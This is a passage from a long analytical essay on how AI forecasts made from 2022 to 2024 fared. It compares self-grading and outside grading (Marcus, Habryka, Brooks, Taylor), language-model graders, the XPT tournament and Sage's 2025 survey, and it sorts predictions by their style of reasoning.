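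Comparing industries is more informative than tracking the national average because AI use varies widely between them. Syverson plotted how much each sector's contribution to productivity growth had changed since before the pandemic against the share of its firms using AI in 2025. Sectors that used AI more had improved more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which had improved a lot while using little AI. Excluding retail makes the correlation more than twice as strong, but there is no good reason to exclude a sector because it doesn't fit.

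These are the figures most likely to separate the camps:

| Figure | When | Evidence for a large effect | Evidence for a small effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth for the 2020s, which settles Brynjolfsson's bet | Early 2030 | Well above 1.8%, with growth still rising in 2028 and 2029 | Below 1.8% |
| TFP by industry for 2025 to 2030 | Late 2031 | Information, finance and professional services speed up while construction and mining don't | No link with AI use |
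| Average productivity growth for 2027 to 2031 | Early 2032 | 3% or more | About 1.5% |
| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | Every year to 2029 | The gap with other jobs keeps widening, including in healthy companies | The gap closes as hiring recovers |

The industry figures deserve the most weight, since a recession or a building boom would affect the national average whether or not AI was helping. None of these figures can show whether Acemoglu's forecast or the lower half of McKinsey's range is more accurate, because the two forecasts differ by less than the BLS's ordinary revisions.

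A much larger effect would show up sooner. Syverson mentions boosters who expect AI to add 5 to 10 percentage points a year to productivity growth, several times what any earlier technology has added. Two consecutive years of gains that large would settle the argument without comparing industries. He thinks displaced workers might not find new jobs fast enough if productivity grew at that pace.

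## How much a forecaster's record depends on who grades it

Bureau of Labor Statistics data will settle Brynjolfsson's productivity bet with Gordon, whatever either of them thinks of the result. But most forecasters grade themselves or are graded by a critic, and the same predictions can get very different grades.

### Seven predictions, two grades

On 10 March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. Around New Year, he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat about o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum for discussing AI, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction, asked which version fitted 2024 better, and gave a mark from 0 to 1.

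| Marcus's prediction | Marcus's view | Habryka's view | Habryka's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7-10 GPT-4 level models" | There were many | There were more than 20 | 0.35 |
| "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | GPT-5 never came | Reasoning models were a massive advance | 0 |
| "Price wars" | Right | Right, though vague | 1 |
| "Very little moat for anyone" | Right | Mostly right | 0.8 |
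| "No robust solution to hallucinations" | Right | Right | 1 |
| "Modest lasting corporate adoption" | Companies adopted less than most people expected | Companies adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology | 0 |
| "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways" | Modest at best, leaving out chipmakers | Very high, and concentrated in a few companies | 0.1 |

Habryka's scores of 0.35, 0, 1, 0.8, 1, 0 and 0.1 add up to 3.25 out of 7, or 46%. He thought a reasonable grader might give a total of 4, but that 5 would be a stretch.

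The two men nearly agreed about moats, meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors out. Habryka deducted 0.2 because the same AI companies had led for years, which he would not expect if their positions were weak.

To count the models, Habryka used Epoch AI's list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. The list has 20 for 2024, but some companies appear several times. Counting companies instead gives 11, one above Marcus's range. Marcus's last prediction, about profits split "7-10 ways", suggests that he was thinking of companies, but he wrote "models".

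The dispute about profits also comes from wording. Habryka counted Nvidia, which he said earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent on their operations. Marcus had meant the companies that build models, and one of Habryka's supporters thought this was obvious. Even on Marcus's reading, the prediction was not fully correct, because by his own account most of those companies lost money and there were hardly any profits to split.

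Adoption is harder to grade, because the two men also disagreed about the facts. Habryka pointed to companies everywhere trying to put AI into their products. Marcus replied that trials are not adoption and that many companies hadn't got the returns they expected. American surveys found that the share of firms using AI was growing by 38% to 78% a year, but even at 78% growth, a 4% share would reach only 7% a year later. The word "lasting" made the prediction impossible to grade at the end of 2024. It is also unclear whether Marcus meant that adoption would be modest and would last, or that only a modest part of it would last.

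### The GPT-5 call

Marcus called the grading "incredibly uncharitable". He was most annoyed about GPT-5, because he got no credit for his risky but correct prediction that it would not arrive.

Prediction markets partly support Marcus. In January 2024 they gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving before January 2025, and in May their median arrival date was still December 2024. A forecast of 76% would have a Brier score of 0.58 on that question. If Marcus had given an 80% chance that GPT-5 would not arrive by then, his score would have been 0.04.

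But Marcus had also allowed for a "disappointing GPT-5", which made his prediction much more likely to come true. Suppose the market was right that GPT-5 had a 76% chance of being released, and that a released GPT-5 had a one-in-three chance of disappointing people. The prediction then had a 24% + 76% × 1/3 = 49% chance of coming true, about twice the chance that GPT-5 would not appear. Whether a model disappoints is also a matter of opinion. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus called it "underwhelming".

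The larger problem is that the prediction contained two claims, and only one came true. GPT-5 did not appear, but o1 and o3 did, and AI has since improved faster than it did before reasoning models. One reader noted that the prediction would have been wrong if OpenAI had named one of its reasoning models GPT-5, with no change in the technology, and thought half credit was reasonable. Another suggested that Marcus could have predicted that no company would release a system in 2024 whose larger-scale next-word training put it as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3. That would have been fairly clearly right, though the reader thought few well-informed people would have disagreed with it.

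Marcus's score of 7 and Habryka's of 3.25 differ by 3.75 points. About 2.55 of these come mainly from disagreement over what the words meant: 0.65 for the number of models, 1 for the massive advance and 0.9 for profits. The other 1.2 concern adoption and moats, where the evidence was also in dispute. On the six-verdict scale used for other predictions, price wars, moats and hallucinations are right, the number of models and the massive advance are partly right, profits are wrong and adoption is not checkable. That makes 3 of the 6 checkable predictions right, or 4 with half credit for the partly right ones, which is closer to Habryka's grade than to Marcus's.

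Neither total includes Marcus's clearest mistake that year, because he made that prediction separately from the seven. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and in the same review he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

### Language models as graders

When only a few predictions are checked, the result may depend on who chose them. One remedy is to grade everything a person has written, which takes too long for most people but not for a language model. In March 2026, davegoldblatt (2026) published a dataset of 2,218 claims from 474 posts in Gary Marcus's newsletter since May 2022, in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Claude and ChatGPT analysed the claims separately, and a further step reconciled their results. Among claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best on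 specific, technical claims.

The results varied by subject. In a discussion of the dataset, reproduced on the news reader frontpage, davegoldblatt said that the evidence supported 57% of the 120 claims about hallucination and contradicted 41% of the 63 claims about a bubble. The evidence was strongest against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often even as the contradictions accumulated.

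No person checked the verdicts. Claude scored all 2,218 claims on its own judgment, without recording its reasons or sources. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation. One critic pointed out that a company's blog is unlikely to confirm a harsh claim about the company. When the critic asked why Claude had marked a claim about Tesla as supported, davegoldblatt conceded that the dataset gave no reason beyond "Claude said so" and agreed that it was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

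Language models often disagree about what is true. The fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading models 1,000 claims that users had recently submitted and had each model choose a verdict on a scale from true to false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same verdict for 65% of the claims. Agreement between pairs ranged from 53% to 75%, and the highest was between two versions of the same Google model, one with internet search and one without. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that a single model is not enough, and newer models may agree more. Models that agree can also both be wrong, because they learn from similar text.

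Both models graded Marcus as more right than wrong, so any bias they might have against critics of their makers was not strong enough to turn the overall result against him.

A more serious problem is that the dataset counts claims that aren't predictions. Critics found that many of the supported claims were opinions or things nobody disputes, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Others described the present, such as the claim that driver-assistance software in 2023 worked only in easy conditions. Claude marked that claim as supported, and it may well be true.

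Counting every claim equally also lets forecasters raise their scores by repeating safe claims. Suppose a writer says 90 times that models still make mistakes and predicts ten times that the industry will collapse within a year. If it doesn't collapse, the writer is right 90% of the time, even though readers may have sold their shares because of the ten wrong predictions. Davegoldblatt accepted this point, calling the overall accuracy "a distraction".

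### Wording fixed in advance

Brooks shows how a forecaster can grade himself in a way that others can check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. They predate the 2022 to 2024 period, but his method is useful. He has never changed the wording of the predictions, and he puts his comments in a separate column. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that overall they held up "pretty well" but were a little too optimistic. For example, he expected a conversational agent that remembered long-term context to be available by 2025, which he now says was too optimistic.

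Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions but keeps their original text, so readers can disagree with his verdicts. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would build on already published work. He counts this as correct because LLMs became the next big thing in 2023 and build on a 2017 paper, though he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs. A stricter grader could mark the prediction wrong, because LLMs are a form of deep learning.

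The meaning of a prediction can change even if its wording stays the same. Companies once used "self-driving" for cars that needed no human help, but the term now covers Waymo's cars, which can get instructions from staff when the software can't handle a situation. In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the promised one but fall short of it. The distinction is fair, but it also lets him avoid a miss when something arrives sooner than he predicted.

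He has since changed a definition in the other direction. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he agreed to count taxis that get remote help. This makes his prediction easier to disprove, so he deserves more trust than if he had loosened the definition in his favour. He still expects to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

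In the same post Brooks graded seven predictions before their dates had passed, six of them in his own favor. His reasons are good, but a surprise could still overturn some of the grades. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem this year, about 28 years before the median date in a 2024 survey of AI researchers.

### The opposite, written down

In most of his predictions, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is right if the event happens in that year, thirty years later or never. Brooks predicted that people would land on Mars no earlier than 2032. He now considers that date "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark the prediction as not wrong when 2032 comes.

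Writing down the opposite of a prediction shows what would refute it. The opposite of a landing "no earlier than 2032" is a landing "before 2032", so only an early landing can refute the prediction. A prediction of "between 2032 and 2040" tells readers much more, because a late landing would also refute it. Marcus made this kind of prediction when he forecast "7-10" models, and one reader told him that "7+" would have won him the point. A grader who ignores how difficult a prediction is gives forecasters a reason to be vague.

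Habryka wrote the opposites of Marcus's predictions after the year ended, which gave him some freedom in choosing them. He defined the opposite of "modest" adoption as either almost none or some of the fastest in American history, though many people would stop calling adoption modest well before it was that fast. He also changed his opposite for the "massive advance" after a reader suggested a simpler one. If Marcus had published the opposites in March 2024, he and Habryka would have had much less to argue about.

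### An outside grader

Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, a figure from Kurzweil's own grading. The programmer Luu graded the same predictions and found that 7% had, a far larger gap than the one between Marcus and Habryka. The true figure may lie between the two, but readers can learn very little from Kurzweil's grade when another grader's is so different.

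Outside graders have biases too. When Luu reviewed Zitron's record, he had ChatGPT list the predictions without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, then read the posts himself and dropped untestable predictions. He was scathing about Zitron but corrected another critic who had wrongly marked Zitron's forecast about OpenAI's survival as failed. Luu also misread a remark that was probably about GPT-4.5 as one about GPT-5, and fixed the error when a reader pointed it out. He writes that reading a long series of bad arguments makes a grader careless, and that a team scoring independently would do better.

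Jessica Taylor, who compiles the yearly lists, mostly grades other people. In *2025 in AI predictions* she judged 12 predictions about 2025. She marked one correct, Marcus's claim about his bet with Brundage, and one partly correct. She marked the other ten false to varying degrees, and nine of those overestimated AI. The tenth was her own, and her willingness to mark it false by the same rules makes her grading more believable. In 2023 she had guessed that models would still fail a certain word puzzle, or something similar that people find easy, and she wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models.

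Taylor warned of a selection effect in her list, so her 12 verdicts are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The date of grading also matters. At the end of 2025, she marked as false McLau's forecast that a Millennium problem would be solved, but the event followed soon afterward. Two outside graders can also disagree. Witt's reading of Aschenbrenner's essay was more generous than the scorecard for it.

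It also helps if outsiders write the questions. In December 2024 a forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence answered the group Sage's survey about the end of 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks, four were about OpenAI's categories of dangerous capability, and one each was about AI revenue and public interest. After Sage published the answers, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Because Sage had written the questions, she could not leave out the one on revenue afterwards, as Marcus left investors out of his seven.

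Not every outsider can write questions that precisely. The creator of a prediction market on Marcus's forecasts for 2029, *gary marcus 2029 ai predications*, called his verdicts for 2024 "somewhat debatable" and plans to settle the market by "general consensus". When another user offered more exact criteria, the creator doubted they would give the right answer more often. A precise rule can miss the point of a prediction, but a vague one gives the judge more power over the result, which is why the creator has promised not to bet.

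### An easy baseline

Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He didn't give a verdict for each one, but the total is believable given what he predicted, such as that hallucinations and copyright lawsuits would continue and that the United States would still have little regulation of AI. Nine of the 17 were that something would "continue", so anyone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have done nearly as well. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce (about 17 million people in the United States), and probably less than 5%.

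Marcus's predictions were useful to readers who believed Musk's claims about 2025, but his score of 16 out of 17 doesn't show how good he is at forecasting, because the questions were easy. Luu makes the same point about the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and gets half of them wrong has an average score of 0.49. Adding 90 near-certain predictions at 99%, all correct, lowers the average to 0.05 without making the bold predictions any more reliable.

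Marcus sorted his predictions for 2025 by confidence, which few public figures do. He predicted with medium confidence that valuations of the major AI companies could start to fall, but OpenAI's kept rising. Checking his calibration would require grading his predictions at every confidence level.

Graders can also disagree about the baseline. A reader of Habryka's critique pointed out that "7-10" models had seemed high to the people Marcus talked to and low to the people Habryka talked to, who by mid-2023 expected dozens because of how many chips Nvidia was making. Each man compared the prediction with what his own circle believed. Using a published market price or a simple rule as the baseline avoids this problem.

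The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts. It publishes each one with its verdict and the reason for it, so readers can compare its grades with their own. It advises readers to treat its partial verdicts with suspicion. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% if the partly right forecasts get half credit.

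Most of these forecasts were about unusual events, such as a particular takeover failing, so a score near 50% is better than it looks. A simple baseline is a forecaster who bets against every one of them. That person gets full credit for each miss and half credit for each partial verdict:

| Year of forecast | Number | State of AI Report | Betting against every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 59 | 59% | 41% |
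| 2025 | 10 | 45% | 55% |
| All | 69 | 57% | 43% |

Over the whole period the State of AI Report did clearly better than the baseline. On its 2025 forecasts it did worse, with two right, five partly right and three wrong. Ten forecasts are too few to separate poor judgment from bad luck, and the score depends on how much credit a grader gives for partial success. It would be 70% if the five partly right forecasts counted as right and 20% if they counted as wrong.

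## Which ways of reasoning gave better forecasts

Marcus and the State of AI Report each chose their own predictions, so their scores cannot show how skeptics and boosters would have done on the same questions. Tournaments and surveys allow a fairer comparison.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to see whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast better. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before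 ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had put on AI progress as great as what followed:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, the high-school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
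| The best score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters' ranges are about right, actual scores fall above the middle of the range about as often as below it. Over many questions, the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one should therefore average about 50%. Both groups averaged far below that, so both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

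The Olympiad question is the best suited to a Brier score, because an AI either wins gold by a given date or doesn't. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, while the specialists gave 8.6% and scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, where lower is better. The specialists did about as well as Christiano and worse than Yudkowsky.

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results had the same cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better only if the questions were independent.

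Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The specialists were less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

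In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Optimism about one's own field would explain both results, and an outsider in 2022 could not have used that optimism to tell which field was about to speed up.

### Simple rules and averages

The institute also compared the participants with educated members of the public and with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The participants beat the public, whose typical score matched that of a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat either rule.

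Forecasts of no change did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, they would have done very badly. Extrapolating the trend is more impressive because it can do well whether a quantity changes slowly or quickly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. Averaging helps because the Brier score squares errors, so one large error adds more to it than two errors half the size. If one person gives 20% and another 60% to an event that happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Their average forecast, 40%, scores 0.36, which is better because lower scores are more accurate.

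Discussion helped much less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views on the long-term risks, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Discussion seems to have worsened the forecasts on one question, the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030. In a 2023 essay, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that both groups expected it to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader who checked the details found that the specialists had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion. The question is open until 2030, but the five largest cloud companies are spending about $800 billion on infrastructure this year, so the specialists' first answers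 were almost certainly better.

Cotra expected a training run to pass $1 billion by 2025. AI companies publish too little about their training costs for anyone to grade her forecast, but she was clearly right that costs would rise.

### Learning from one surprise

Forecasters had underestimated language models before the XPT. In a 2021 contest that Steinhardt ran on the forecasting platform Hypermind, professional forecasters expected a score of about 13% on MATH, but Google reached 50%. They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower MATH score than they did, and thought most of his colleagues would have predicted a lower score still.

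A year later he forecast both scores for July 2023 and did much better. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in that second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark scores.

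One guess at the reason is that expecting little change has worked well for superforecasters on most subjects, so a single surprise is not enough to make them drop the habit. Another guess, from a reader of Cotra and Piper's essay, is that superforecasters defer to each other because they know the others have good records.

Researchers who improved models' benchmark scores were not necessarily better at predicting what models could do outside those benchmarks. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016, and again in mid-2022, when AI would reach a list of practical milestones. The 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated, though language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. In 2022, respondents thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT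 could do it within months.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

In late 2024, Sage opened its survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 to the public on its site AI Digest. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most came from people with a few years' experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group seemed especially likely to overestimate AI.

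| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Share of 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
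| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annual revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

An 80% range should contain the result 80% of the time, and across the five benchmarks the forecasters' ranges did so 81% of the time on average. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because all the forecasters were predicting the same five outcomes, which makes the data closer to five tests than to several hundred.

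The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, the median of those made after it was about 10% above, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. From the reasons people gave, Epoch AI thinks many relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected the labs to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking looks dangerous.

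The forecasters' largest error was to underestimate revenue, the opposite of the error critics of AI hype would expect. This was partly because Sage's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, while the three companies' actual run rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

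Cotra, the Planned Obsolescence writer who graded her own answers, finished third in the survey. She said she "completely bombed" on revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She wondered whether she had confused a year's revenue with an annualised December figure, but concluded that this made no difference because she must have multiplied Sage's starting figure by the growth she expected. Applying the same multiple to a starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, still a fifth too low.

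She forecast a combined run rate of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed $300 billion. OpenAI's run rate is about $50 billion, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Their total is already above her median without xAI or any growth since September, so her forecast will probably be too low again, though by much less. She also thought that at the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. This year's mathematical results make that look wrong too.

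The respondents did less well on questions about harm. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for hacking in 2025, a 65% chance that it would do so for models acting on their own, and a 30% chance for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' average Brier score was (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the last question, where many doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in making a weapon.

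People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less well than people who expected them later, but if the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 39% of the time. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. A good record of predicting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose AGI forecasts to believe.

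### Why collected claims overshot

This seems to contradict *2025 in AI predictions*, where most of the claims Taylor graded overestimated AI. The selection effect she warned of explains part of the difference.

Suppose 100 people privately forecast a benchmark score that turns out to be 70%. Their median forecast is 60%, but the ten most optimistic say 85% or more. If only those ten post their forecasts online, someone collecting those posts will find overestimates of at least 15 points, while a survey of all 100 will find a median underestimate of 10 points. One of Taylor's entries has this pattern. A poster predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, by the end of 2025, and the best score was about 37%.

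The two collections also cover different kinds of claim. Sage asked how high a number would go. Taylor's list includes claims that AI would cross a threshold requiring many abilities at once, such as Musk's "smarter than any single human" and a forecast that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. A forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still wrong about such a threshold, because AI won't cross it if even one ability is missing. The narrower technical claims on Taylor's list came closer. One person expected an openly available model as good as o3, small enough to run on a modest set of chips, by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor marked this false "but close", since a model with a similar score arrived a quarter later.

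Revenue shows the opposite pattern because customers pay for the tasks a model does well. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at running a café can still earn billions. Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as AGI optimists expect, but useful only as fast as pessimists expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception.

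### Forty-three predictions, sorted by argument

Few of the public predictions from 2022 to 2024 came with probabilities, so we can compare only how they turned out. The table sorts 43 settled predictions from 21 people by the main argument behind each. It leaves for later the predictions that are open, can't be checked or are only right "so far", as well as the Olympiad bet, because both bettors thought a gold medal was unlikely.

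| Way of reasoning | Right | Partly right | Late | Wrong | Whose predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at a specific defect in present models | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Marcus (9), Bender, Taylor |
| Continuing a trend | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Aschenbrenner (2), Amodei, Altman, Alexander |
| Reasoning about competition between companies | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Marcus (4), Aschenbrenner |
| Separating capability from deployment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Amodei |
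| Insider confidence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Musk (2), Altman, Suleyman, Habib, Chen, McLau, Taelin |
| Expecting a plateau or a crash | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Marcus (4), Zitron (2), Gates, Chau |
| "Impossible in principle" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | LeCun, Chollet, Vitor |
| Base rates from past technologies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Zitron |
| Judging by how hard a test looks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Barnett and Besiroglu |

Altman's prediction that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4 counts as right for the same reason that Gates's prediction of a plateau counts as wrong. Predictions that Amodei and Altman based on scaling are listed under trends, while Altman's prediction of when people would stop talking about hallucinations is listed under insider confidence. If both men's scaling predictions were listed under insider confidence instead, that row would have 2 right out of 10, and the trend row 1 out of 3.

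Predictions about present defects did best, and they were also the easiest. Most were that a flaw in the current model would remain in the next one, and three of Marcus's nine are about hallucination. In davegoldblatt's much larger dataset, Marcus was also most accurate when he was specific and technical. The one miss was Taylor's prediction about a word puzzle, which looked two years ahead and so left time for reasoning models to arrive. LeCun also named a concrete failure, the object on the moving table, but he went wrong by saying "never" where Marcus usually said "in the next model".

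**Trends.** Aschenbrenner's prediction of a $100 billion company is the only clear miss in this row, and it went beyond what his own curve implied. People can also disagree about which curve to extend. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the length of programming tasks that models can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

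Insiders, meaning executives and developers, mostly had the direction right. Hallucination became rarer, and AI solved a Millennium problem. But they got the date or the size of the change wrong, and inside knowledge should have helped with both.

Plateaus and crashes are hard to predict because the earlier trend doesn't show them coming, and a forecaster has to name both the event and the time. Luu describes a 2024 argument by Zitron that models would not hallucinate any less, so AI was stuck at that year's level. Anyone who had seen a program run its own code and fix the errors had reason to doubt this. Marcus may yet be right about a crash, but the date he first gave was almost two years before he wrote, on 5 November, that the bubble "may finally have popped" (Marcus 2026, *Marcus on AI*).

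LeCun, Chollet and Vitor each had a theory of what language models lacked and therefore could not do. Chollet's theory has held up fairly well, but developers changed the method the models used.

The arguments from base rates and from deployment have the fewest settled predictions because they are mostly about slow changes. Caplan is losing his bet, but it runs until 2029, and the economists' productivity forecasts run into the 2030s. So far the economy looks much as people who separated capability from deployment expected, with modest measured effects despite fast technical progress. If productivity growth stays ordinary for another five years, their way of reasoning may turn out to have given better forecasts than any other in the table.

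**Apparent difficulty.** Barnett and Besiroglu have company outside the table, in Goldman Sachs's ranking of programming and in the respondents who missed on Cybench.

### Skeptics against boosters

Here are the same 43 predictions grouped by camp. Gates, Taylor, Barnett and Besiroglu count as skeptics based only on their predictions here.

| | Right | Partly right | Late | Wrong | Strict hit rate |
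|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 12 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 43% |
| Skeptics, without present defects | 2 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12% |
| Boosters | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 27% |
| Boosters, without insider confidence | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 57% |

The skeptics lead by 16 points overall, but removing one kind of prediction from either side reverses the order. With groups of 28 and 15 predictions, a gap of that size could easily be chance even if all 43 were independent. They are far from independent, because Marcus made 17 of them and a single event, the arrival of reasoning models, helped decide the verdicts on Gates, Chollet, Chau and several others.

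Sorting the forecasts introduces bias, because whoever decides whether each one rested on a trend or on confidence already knows how it turned out. The sample also leaves out everyone who quietly expected roughly what happened, as well as long-range forecasts, which might favour either side. These counts can support a suspicion that the kind of argument matters more than the camp, but not an estimate of how much more.

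### One big idea or several

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the XPT paper, reached a similar conclusion about political experts long before ChatGPT. According to the economist John Kay, Tetlock tested about 30,000 predictions by 300 experts and found that the experts did a little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, and that how the experts thought mattered more than what they thought.

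Tetlock borrowed his two types from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs apply a single theory to every subject with great confidence. Foxes combine ideas that may conflict, and revise their views when events surprise them. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

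Nobody gave the AI forecasters Tetlock's questionnaires, and anyone classifying them as foxes or hedgehogs now would already know how their forecasts turned out. Parts of his finding can still be checked. In both the survey and the XPT, optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate, as he found. The XPT also supports his finding that experts have trouble beating extrapolation. The median's advantage over individuals fits too, because a median combines a group's views roughly as one fox combines several views.

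Marcus's record fits the hedgehog pattern because he did best where his central idea, that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples, applied directly. He was right in all nine of his predictions about present defects. He was never fully right in his four predictions about plateaus, funding and a crash, which extended the idea to scaling and investors. An unreliable product can still attract a great deal of money. Aschenbrenner's central idea was effective compute, and he too did better at predicting compute than at predicting whether open models would fade.

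Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning is flawed and most resembles that of the futurist Kurzweil, who in 2001 predicted unbounded human lifespans by 2011. Although Zitron keeps predicting that progress will stop and Kurzweil that it will explode, both can respond to a failed prediction by moving the date.

Tetlock found that people who draw on many ideas forecast better than people who rely on one big idea. The strongest evidence against this comes from superforecasters, who should be the best examples of the first group. They earned the name through accurate forecasts on many subjects, but they were the most wrong about AI benchmarks. Amodei, who had one big idea about scaling, made the best forecast of when AI would converse like a human.

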